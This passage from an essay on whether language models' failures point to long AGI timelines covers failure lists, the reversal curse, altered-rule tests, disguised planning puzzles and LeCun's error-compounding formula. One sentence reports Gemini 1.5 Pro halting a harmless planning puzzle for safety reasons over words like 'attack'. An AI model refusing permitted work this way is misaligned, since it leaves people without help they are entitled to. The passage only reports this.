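A year later Hofstadter's view of the technology had changed. In an interview quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), he said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and that "that just shows that I'm naive". (The signals do loop in one sense, because each token a language model produces becomes part of its next input.) According to the same post, he had been saying such things in private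 since at least 2014, so the change was less sudden than it looked. But he did not come to like the technology. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (Mill, 2023) quotes him calling models such as GPT-4 "repellent and threatening to humanity".

Alexander recalls an earlier prediction by Hofstadter, who wrote in 1979 that any program able to beat chess grandmasters would also be able to find chess boring and prefer poetry. Deep Blue, the program that did beat them, couldn't even play checkers. Hofstadter had wrongly expected that beating grandmasters would require general intelligence.

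### GPT-4 and after

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that it correctly answered all fifteen items in Alexander's retest, including the lawyer and the top. The tester kept the original wording except for asking for short answers, and by then the questions had been on the web for up to three years. One commenter doubted that this alone would have helped, because the published pages contained GPT-3's bad answers and no better ones, but Marcus and Davis had printed good answers to several of their questions, such as tipping the table on its side. Another commenter reworded a couple of the items and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is some evidence against memorization, though from very few items.

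Marcus replied that OpenAI had disclosed so little about GPT-4's training that nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures. He was right that the lack of disclosure made this difficult, but it also limits what he could conclude from the failures he later found.

New lists of failures followed. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) granted that GPT-4 was a very substantial improvement, but tested it on 21 reasoning problems and concluded that it could not reason. Davis's later subjects, listed in *Reports on Informal Experiments*, are very different from the earlier dry cleaning and cookie problems. They include science problems, meter and rhyme, and pictures of bicycles with labeled parts.

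In early 2025 Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT for a table of American states with their population, area and median household income. The table left out several states, and he took this and other mistakes as evidence that expectations of AGI were a case of "the madness of crowds". That version ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, already available for $20 a month when he published, listed all fifty states and made none of the other mistakes he had reported.

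### What a list of failures can show

Suppose a model answers 95% of 1,000 simple questions correctly, and a critic publishes only the 50 it got wrong. Readers can't tell this model from one that got 500 wrong and whose critic published the funniest 50. Fifty failures are also enough for several articles, since *GPT-3, Bloviator* used only six. Even if the next model gets just 1% of the questions wrong, the critic will have ten new failures to publish.

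The retests have the opposite fault of overstating improvement. A second model that also errs on 5% of questions, but on different ones scattered at random, would make two or three mistakes on the old list of 50. It would score about 95% where its predecessor scored zero, although it is no better overall. A fair comparison has to include questions that the first model got right.

Both critics and admirers of GPT-2 and GPT-3 have handpicked the outputs they present. Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, describes his results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and mentions leaving out about ten correct runs of one story. Marcus complained with good reason about an interview with GPT-2 in The Economist, in which each printed answer had been chosen over four that were less coherent or less funny.

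Asking each question only once adds to the problem. If a model gets each of 100 questions right four times out of five, a tester who asks each one once will record about 20 failures, even though the model can answer every question. For example, Marcus and Davis kept only questions that a game powered by a version of GPT-3 had answered badly, and GPT-3 then passed 45% of the tests they ran. They knew their sample was small. Marcus compared their limited access to "playing 20 questions" and said it could yield no more than a pretty good hunch.

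Some of GPT-3's failures depended on the exact text of the prompt. One prompt about a jury went wrong because it ended in an extra space, and removing the space made the arithmetic come out right. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, another LessWrong post, reports that the original GPT-3 handled Marcus's GPT-2 questions well if the prompt first presented the model as Stephen Hawking, answering clearly and correctly. Marcus and Davis had found a version of the grape-juice question that GPT-3 got right, but they pointed out that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. (Their version offered two options, so a guess would have been right half the time.) This is a fair reason not to rely on GPT-3, but it is weak evidence that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge, since some wording brought it out. Premise 2, the claim that the design causes the failures, needs evidence that the ability is missing,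 and unreliable answers alone don't provide it.

The lists also had no human scores. The five-year-old whom Alexander questioned got 73% to GPT-3's 63%, a gap of a question and a half if Alexander counted all fifteen questions. One child is a weak baseline, but the result shows why a baseline matters. Alexander also cites interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria conducted with Uzbek peasants in the Soviet Union. Luria told one man that there are no camels in Germany and that the city of B is in Germany, then asked whether B has camels. The man said he didn't know because he had never seen a German village, and added that if B was large it should have camels. His answer doesn't show that he had no model of the world. He wasn't used to treating such questions as exercises in logic, and GPT-3 may have failed some of Marcus's questions for a similar reason.

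Within three years, newer models could answer most of the questions on the 2020 lists, and a model already on sale at the time could answer most of those on the early 2025 list. If a current model fails a new list of short, easy questions, a successor will therefore probably answer most of them before long. The record gives less reason to expect this for different kinds of problems, such as controlling a robot or working for months on one project.

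The fact that newer models clear these lists also doesn't show that progress will continue up to human ability. Models that improved steadily toward a ceiling below human ability would clear each list too, until they neared the ceiling. A new list of failures is equally uninformative, because critics can write one as long as the error rate is above zero. To find out whether progress will stop short of human ability, testers would have to choose kinds of problem in advance, write new examples of each for every new model, ask each question several times, and give the same questions to people. One commenter on the GPT-4 retest asked for something similar, arguing that if some class of problems stays hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that they keep failing.

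## The reversal curse

In September 2023, *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues) gave skeptics a better example than the handpicked failures, because researchers could trace this one to the training method itself. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. The paper showed that language models often can't do this. A model that learns "A is B" from sentences in that order may fail to name A when given B.

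### Two experiments

In the first experiment, Berglund and his coauthors fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of texts. Because the people were invented, they could not have appeared in GPT-3's earlier training data, and the experimenters controlled the order of every fact. The name always came first for 30 of the people, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first for another 30. A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed.

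When a question followed the trained order, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions and the right description for 50% of names. Descriptions are harder to match word for word. In the opposite order, the model scored 0.1% or less. The correct name was no more probable than a random one. This was true of all four sizes of GPT-3 tested, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

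The second experiment used real people. GPT-4 could name the parents of 1,000 celebrities 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Berglund and his coauthors then asked it to name each parent's child. GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten tries at each question. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. The researchers treat this result as more tentative because they did not know what GPT-4's training data contained. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about individuals, though Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

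### The case against scaling

Marcus wrote that he wished he had thought of the paper himself. He asked whether anyone could "really say we are close to AGI" when a system had seen what must be billions of examples of symmetrical relationships and still failed on such an elementary one. He linked the result to his own argument about training space and to a 1988 critique of neural networks by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that a mind that can understand *a* in relation to *b* can also understand *b* in relation to *a*. He added that in mathematics a single counterexample refutes a conjecture.

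The comparison with mathematics is a good argument against the claim that language models draw every valid inference from their training data, but not against Scott Alexander's position, because he had expected newer models to keep making some mistakes.

But the reversal curse gave Marcus evidence that model size made no difference, which his own lists had lacked. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that ordinary training failed completely on a toy version of the task, and thought scaling alone was unlikely to solve it. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, went further and called the failure inherent in next-token prediction.

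### Why training works in one direction

Take a text with just two tokens, A and then B. Training lowers

−log *p*(A) − log *p*(B | A)

where *p*(B | A) is the probability of B after A. The probability of A after B, *p*(A | B), does not appear. In a consistent set of probabilities, *p*(A) × *p*(B | A) equals *p*(B) × *p*(A | B), so learning one side would settle the other. A neural network, however, calculates each probability separately from its parameters, and nothing in the training makes the results agree. Kitouni and colleagues point out that this goes beyond reversal. Someone could predict the tokens of a five-token sentence in 120 different orders, and ordinary training uses one of them.

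Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analyze a model simple enough to work through by hand. Its simplest form is a table of scores, with a row for each token that can come first and a column for each token that can follow. The model turns a row into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

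Suppose there are four tokens, "Daphne", "Uriah", "director" and "composer", and every score starts at 0, so each token has a 25% chance of coming next. Now train once on "Daphne director", with a learning rate of 1. In the "Daphne" row, the score for "director" rises by 0.75 and the other three scores fall by 0.25. The probability of "director" after "Daphne" becomes

*e*^0.75 ÷ (*e*^0.75 + 3*e*^−0.25) ≈ 48%

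The probability of "Daphne" after "director" is still 25%, because it depends on the "director" row, which this step did not change. More training pushes the probability of "director" after "Daphne" toward 100% but leaves the reverse at 25%. GPT-3 behaved in much the same way with the invented celebrities.

In a real language model, different tokens share parameters, so training on a fact in one order could affect the reversed fact. Zhu and colleagues also proved a result for a version of the model in which each token is a random list of numbers and all tokens share the same parameters. If the lists are long enough, cutting the error on the training data to a fraction *f* of its starting value leaves the error on the reversed fact at no less than *f*^ε of its own starting value, where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.01, cutting the training error a thousandfold leaves at least 93% of the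 error on the reversed fact. This holds even if the model sees many other pairs in both orders. The researchers proved similar results for one-layer transformers under further assumptions, and saw the same asymmetry in experiments with deeper ones.

A method that automatically strengthened both directions would also cause mistakes. "John is tall" should not teach a model to write "tall is John", and Alice may like Bob without Bob liking Alice. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a reversal as valid only if the relation has a proper inverse, such as "child of" for "parent of". A good learner would work out which relations have inverses and use them to reverse facts it had seen in only one order.

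### Facts in the prompt

The same models can easily reverse a fact in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 three worked examples, then gave it a statement about an invented celebrity and asked for it the other way around. Every model size scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one. Weaker models may fail even at this. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tests small GPT-2 models for a reversal curse within the prompt, using father-son relationships, and treats the problem as more or less resolved in the larger model Mistral.

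GPT-3 could therefore apply the rule to people it had never encountered, and failed only when the fact was stored in its parameters. The networks Marcus trained in 1998, by contrast, could not copy a 1 in a position where they had only seen 0. Marcus accepted that models succeed when the prompt contains the fact, but replied that "you shouldn't have to ask it that way". That is a reasonable complaint about a product, but for timelines it matters more why the model fails. A system that can't apply the relation at all might need a new design, while one that can't reverse facts stored in its parameters may only need a way to get them into the prompt.

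Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two kinds of learning on the same data. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrities or put the whole dataset in its prompt, then measured which of four names it assigned the highest probability for each description. The model was nearly always right with the dataset in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it was nearly always wrong, which is worse than guessing. Fine-tuning had made it favor names it had been trained to output, whatever the description, and the correct name was never one of them.

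But they also found that fine-tuning alone produced correct reversals more often than chance when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that "eagles are a type of bird". Real facts usually have such connections, unlike the facts about invented celebrities, so the first experiment probably exaggerates how much the curse matters in practice.

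### Remedies

One remedy is to train on text in both directions. Golovneva and colleagues added a backward copy of each training text but kept names intact, so a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth began with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ended with "Cruise". When they also reversed the word order within names, the model learned names backward and could not give a full name. Kitouni and colleagues instead hid a random share of the tokens in each text, from almost none to almost all, and trained the model to fill them in.

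| Remedy | Reversed question | Ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward text with names intact (Golovneva and colleagues) | Name an invented person from a full set of biographical details | 0% | 99% |
| Backward text, with names intact in only 5% of it and every word reversed in the rest | Name a real celebrity from a parent | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Filling in hidden tokens (Kitouni and colleagues) | Recall the first half of an invented pair from the second | 0% | 100% |
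| Filling in hidden tokens | Name an invented person from a birth date | 0% | 68% |
| Filling in hidden tokens | Answer questions about Wikipedia passages | 4.3% | 7.9% |

Both remedies worked well on invented data but gave only small gains on real text. The real-text scores were low partly because the models were small and recalled little in either direction. The one tested on celebrities had 1.4 billion parameters, and with ordinary training it named a celebrity's parent at most 1.6% of the time. A model trained on backward text still almost never named a person when given only a birth date, because in a backward biography the name follows all the other details, and the model learns to predict it from all of them together.

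Some existing models don't predict text strictly from left to right. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a task where Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined the internal activity of models trained to fill in hidden tokens. It found that reversal worked only if training had made the model predict the name itself, and that the models seemed to store the two directions as separate facts.

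Lampinen and colleagues kept the usual training objective but added to the data. They had a language model write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training texts, and fine-tuned on those as well. Accuracy on the invented celebrities rose to about the level reached with the dataset in the prompt. The method is practical because a model does the writing, but it has to be repeated for every body of facts. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, found that rewriting one set of facts did not help with a second set.

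They tried reasoning as an alternative. After fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, they trained it by trial and error to think before it answered. When the answer followed from two separate facts, this worked about as well as putting the dataset in the prompt. Pure reversals stayed difficult. In one successful case, the question described a record-breaking free diver who swam with the Kraken. The model went through the names it could remember, recalling that Cassidy Hammond was an architect and Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards, and looked for one whose description matched. It recalled each description from the name, as it had been trained to do, so it never had to recall a fact in reverse.

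Guessing and checking did much better than fine-tuning alone, but much worse than having the facts in the prompt. Fine-tuning alone failed even with 16 attempts per question. With guessing and checking, the model may never guess the right name, and it sometimes misremembers a description. The dataset also had only 120 names, and a model looking for one person among millions would need some clue to narrow the search.

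### Models of 2025 and 2026

In models on the market, the gap is now fairly small. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in both directions. For example, they might ask a model where Oasis played their first gig, and separately which band first played at the Boardwalk club. They looked at facts that each model had evidently stored, because it could supply them when given the preceding text of the article. Without reasoning, all but one of the models did worse in reverse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts in the direction of the article and 74% in reverse, but with reasoning the gap shrank from nine points to two.

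The reversed direction was no harder in multiple-choice questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models associate the two items in both directions and merely have trouble with recall. But a multiple-choice question supplies the name, so a model can check each option in the direction it learned, much as Gemini did with the free diver. We would therefore expect the same result if the models had stored the fact in only one direction.

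More data probably hides much of the weakness, as Berglund and colleagues suggested it might, because the web states many facts in both orders. Reasoning works around much of the rest. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning helps a model recall simple facts it otherwise can't, but that a false statement in the reasoning makes a false answer more likely. Web search can also work around the weakness by putting the relevant page in the prompt. But nobody has removed the weakness from ordinary training. When Chaudhry and colleagues made sure that the test facts appeared in only one order, fine-tuning on them still didn't enable a model to reverse them.

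The skeptics were right in premise 2 that the reversal curse comes from how developers train language models and that size alone doesn't cure it. The curse gives little support to premise 4, that a replacement is far off, because the first partial remedies appeared within months and most keep the same kind of network. Chaudhry and colleagues do agree with the skeptics that current models have fundamental deficiencies, and they think new designs or objectives might be a more efficient solution than more computation.

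### Human recall

For premise 3 to hold, general intelligence would have to require equally good recall in both directions, and people don't have that either. Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people found it harder to recall material backward than forward, and note that people recite the alphabet more slowly in reverse. Calderon and colleagues compare the models' trouble to having a name on the tip of one's tongue, which people often resolve by thinking about related things.

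The effect is much milder in people, though. Reciting a list backward is a different task from reversing a single fact, and Berglund and his coauthors know of no human result as stark as GPT-3's near-zero scores. Marcus rejects the comparison with people altogether. He argues that nobody would accept a calculator that was slower and less accurate on harder sums just because people are. That is a good reason to want better software, but AGI means matching people, and a model can do that even if it recalls facts better in one direction, as long as it finds the answer about as often as a person would.

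## Familiar problems in altered form

The reversal curse concerns learned facts, but skeptics make a similar complaint about reasoning. They suspect that a model solves many problems by repeating steps from its training data rather than by applying a general method. To test this, researchers alter the problems, as they also do to help detect contamination, and measure how far the score drops. Besides changing names and numbers, they sometimes replace a familiar rule with an unusual one that is about as easy to follow. The original problems serve as a control, which Marcus's lists of failures lacked.

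### Unusual rules and rare ciphers

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues altered eleven tasks in this way. In one, GPT-4 had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. To add 25 and 36, you add 5 and 6 to get eleven, which is one nine with two left over, so you write 2 and carry 1. The answer is 62, but someone who slips back into base 10 will say 61. When GPT-4 worked step by step, it got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It could usually say which number comes next in base 9, so it had not simply missed the instruction.

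Wu and colleagues also invented a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 correctly predicted what a program would do 73.5% of the time in real Python and 24.8% of the time in the invented version. In chess, its accuracy at judging whether opening moves were legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, barely better than guessing, when the knights and bishops swapped starting places. GPT-4 did better on more common variants, such as bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than on rarer ones, such as bases 9 and 11.

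McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted this kind of pattern from the way developers train language models. A network that has learned to predict internet text should do best on tasks that are common there, and on questions whose correct answer is a likely piece of text. They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Three shifts are common online: 1, the simplest; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, a convention on message boards. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, although a person who can count back one letter or three can also count back two.

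GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent sentences. When "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Even with the common shift of 13, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 also reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not.

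The following year, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For example, o1-preview scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters. But the gap came back on harder versions. When every word in a list began with "i", the model sorted it alphabetically more reliably than in reverse. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

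Reasoning training had therefore weakened, but not removed, the effect that McCoy and his coauthors predicted. Models without such training remained poor at rare ciphers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o got at most 36% of ordinary messages exactly right with a shift of 12. *CipherBank* (2025), a test with many kinds of cipher, found no model that did well on all of them. Names often caused errors on two of the harder ciphers. This fits the prediction, since a model can't easily guess a name from the words around it. The base-9 test has had less follow-up, and scores for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find.

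### Planning puzzles in disguise

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his group altered planning problems without changing the rules. They started from Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Their benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), includes versions that replace the names of actions and objects with misleading words or random strings. In Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb". The solver may attack an object only if "province" (nothing is on top of the block), "planet" (the block is on the table) and "harmony" (the solver's hand is empty) all hold. The prompt includes all of these rules. A conventional planning program does not use the meanings of names, so the two puzzles are identical to it.

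Changing the names in a Blocksworld problem made it very different for early language models. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3 and two other models of its time on finding the shortest plan in Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the normal names with misleading words. The best of them succeeded 1.3% of the time. Kambhampati's group later gave o1-preview 600 small problems with three to five blocks. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% with the normal names, 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings. Earlier models had solved a few percent of the problems with misleading words and none of those with random strings.

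In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made the test much harder. They generated 360 new problems of eight types, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and gave the models each problem both with normal names and with random strings in place of those names.

| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random strings | Loss |
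|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The best conventional planner, given half an hour per problem, solved 234. Disguising the problems with random names had become a minor handicap for the strongest language model, though Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random.

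Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognized four of the eight disguised puzzle types, such as Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid. But recognizing puzzles and recalling how to solve them doesn't explain why it did so well, because its total fell by seven problems in the types it recognized and by seven in the types it did not. Recognizing Sokoban from its rules alone is also a kind of abstraction, and skeptics had doubted that language models could do this.

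Changing the form of a familiar problem can even improve a model's performance. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 judged 256 syllogisms. It got all of them right when long random symbols stood for the terms, but only 93.4% when the terms were words, probably because words bring in beliefs about the world that are irrelevant to the logic. Wu and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-4, whose score on logic problems fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when they rewrote the premises to contradict common sense. Despite the perfect score, GPT-5 gave a wrong explanation for roughly a tenth of its correct verdicts.

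Misleading names can also cause failures unrelated to planning. An appendix to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) shows Gemini 1.5 Pro stopping its response to Mystery Blocksworld for safety reasons, presumably because of words such as "attack" and "pain".

### Alice's brother and the small kiwis

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested models on short questions such as: "Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does her brother have?" The answer is five, because Alice is his sister too, but models often answered four, the number in the question. Most models got fewer than 20% of such questions right. GPT-4o did best with 65%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 43%.

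GPT-4's accuracy depended more than it should have on the numbers in the problem. It almost always failed when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost always succeeded when she had four brothers and one sister. Nezhurina and colleagues also asked how many girls there were in the family, which has the same answer as the original question. Even models that had failed the original completely did well on this version, so they could count Alice as a girl but had trouble reasoning from her brother's point of view.

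Reasoning models have since narrowed this gap. o1-preview was almost always right on a more complicated question about Alice's cousins, but on another about two overlapping groups of colleagues, it scored below 60% with some numbers and above 80% with others. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that reasoning models with 32 billion parameters far outperformed the largest ordinary language models on Alice problems, but that their scores still varied a lot when the numbers changed. The original question has been online since 2024, and Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained on it, so a correct answer to that exact wording now means little.

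Later in 2024, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to school arithmetic on a larger scale. The team, most of whom worked at Apple, took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, and wrote 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made versions with one or two extra steps, and others with an added clause that sounds relevant but isn't.

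One problem of the last kind is about a boy called Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does Oliver have? On Sunday he picked 2 × 44 = 88, so the total is

44 + 58 + 88 = 190

OpenAI's o1-mini also worked out that Oliver picked 88 on Sunday. It then subtracted the five small ones to get 83, and answered

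44 + 58 + 83 = 185

In a typical school problem, a remark that begins "but five of them" gives a reason to leave those five out, perhaps because they were rotten. A model that has learned to subtract after such a remark will do so even when the five kiwis are only small and should still be counted.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra steps | Irrelevant clause |
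|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Irrelevant clauses lowered scores the most. Several models did no better even when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current language models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate the reasoning steps in their training data. In the table, however, scores fell much less for the stronger models than for the weaker ones, and o1-preview's score did not fall when questions had extra steps. Scores for newer reasoning models on questions with irrelevant clauses are hard to find, so it is unclear how much these clauses still lower performance.

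### Doubts about the drops

Some of the smaller drops may be due to chance, because each model's original score is based on only 100 questions. Gemma 2 27B, for example, scored 92% on these and 88.3% on the versions with new names and numbers. If its true success rate is 88%, its score on 100 questions would fall between about 82% and 95% nineteen times out of twenty, so the 92% may have been luck.

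Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight showed a statistically significant drop. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the drop in four of the eight. When Długosz and colleagues rewrote the worked examples in the prompt in four other ways, five of the eight no longer showed a significant drop with any of the four versions. A drop that is not significant may still be real, since 100 questions are too few to reliably detect a loss of two or three points. But the evidence that new names and numbers alone confuse language models is much weaker than it first seemed.

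Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops they found are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions, arguing that someone who understands a question should get every version of it right. An ideal reasoner would, but children who understand multiplication still make mistakes. Adding irrelevant clauses cut GPT-4o's accuracy from about 95% to 63%, a drop far too large for the statistics or the larger numbers to explain. Długosz and colleagues did not study this effect.

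Some of the altered questions are also ambiguous, though the kiwi problem is not. The intended answer to the Alice question is right only if all the children have the same parents, since a half-brother might have a different number of sisters. In one of Mirzadeh's problems, the solver must work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Mirzadeh and colleagues count the donation as irrelevant. The models left the donated items out of the calculation, and the word "if" gives a careful reader some reason to do the same.

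An unusual rule can also make a task harder in itself, which lowers the score of any solver, including one that reasons well. Wu and colleagues point out that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10. They also note that a musician asked for a tune in an unfamiliar key may recall it in the usual key first and then transpose it.

### Lower scores and the absence of reasoning

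Even a large and genuine drop doesn't show that a model is only reciting. In base 9, someone who recites base-10 sums gets the wrong answer whenever there is a carry. GPT-4 still got 38.6% of the base-9 sums right, and 88.4% after 16 worked examples in the prompt, so it must have been applying the rule for carrying at least some of the time. Wu and colleagues concluded that the same model can both reason and recite. Nezhurina and colleagues also wrote that they "do not conclude entire absence of reasoning", because in the better models most correct answers came with correct working. They called the reasoning fragile, which describes the results better than the stronger claim by Mirzadeh and colleagues.

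People also rely on familiar forms. In one of Wu's tasks, GPT-4 had to give finger placements for guitar chords, and its score fell from 42.5% with standard tuning to between 10% and 26% with altered tunings. A guitarist used to the standard chord shapes would fumble on a retuned guitar too, at least until they worked out where the notes had moved. Wu and colleagues suspected that people can handle such changes given enough time, but they did not test anyone. Without human scores on the same altered tasks, we can't tell how much of a model's drop reflects a weakness that people don't share.

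Extra time seems to help models, roughly as Wu and colleagues expected it to help people. The original GPT-4 was not a reasoning model and wrote fairly short working, even when told to think step by step. The models whose performance fell least when names were disguised were trained to write long working, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more of it when the names were random.

These studies support premise 2, the claim that the design of language models causes their failures, more strongly than lists of silly mistakes do. McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from the training method, and the predicted effect still appeared in o1-preview. But the argument for long timelines also depends on the weakness persisting as models improve, and on the disguised planning problems the loss in performance shrank from total to 6% within about a year of model releases. A 6% loss would delay general intelligence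 only if the work it had to do were much less familiar than a puzzle with scrambled names.

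## LeCun's argument that errors accumulate

Some skeptics think a language model can fail at even a familiar kind of problem just because the answer is long. Each token the model writes becomes part of the text it continues, so an early mistake can cause later ones. For example, if a model commenting on a chess game wrongly writes that the queen was captured, it may go on to analyze the game as if the queen were gone.

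LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, expressed this as a formula. Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*

LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He called them doomed again at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. By then reasoning models had been on sale for about a year.

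### What the formula assumes

The table gives the chance of a fully correct answer for three values of *e*. The last column is the length at which that chance falls to half, roughly 0.69 ÷ *e*.

| Chance of error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | Even odds at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 steps |

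A thousand tokens is about a page and a half of text. Today's models often write correct programs longer than that, so either their *e* is far below 1% or the formula doesn't describe them.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind LeCun's argument: the chance of error is the same at every step, the errors are independent, and nothing can undo them. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

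The first two assumptions matter a great deal. Suppose a model misreads one question in ten and errs at 10% of the steps in its answer, but makes no errors on the other nine. Its average error rate is 1% per step, yet at least 90% of its answers are right, however long they are. LeCun's own argument about questions a model wasn't trained on implies that errors cluster like this. If he is right, *e* is tiny for common questions and large for rare ones, and novelty causes more wrong answers than length does.

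The third assumption matters even more. If a model corrects 99% of its errors and the remaining 1% ruin the answer, an error rate of 1% per step has the effect of a rate of 0.01%. The chance of a correct answer at 1,000 steps then rises from 0.004% to about 90%. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* similarly objects that a model writing out its working can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end up with the right one. The probability of error then rises and later falls, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow.

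LeCun could reply that *e* counts only the tokens that put a correct answer out of reach, which excludes errors the model later repairs. That makes the formula easier to defend but less useful. A model can nearly always write "that was wrong" and start again, so hardly any single token puts a correct final answer out of reach. The important question is then whether the model will notice its mistake, which the formula can't predict.

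### Multiplication and other chained calculations

On his slide, LeCun cites *Faith and Fate* (2023) as evidence. In it, Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without choosing two adjacent ones. Each task takes many small steps, and accuracy fell from nearly perfect to almost zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time.

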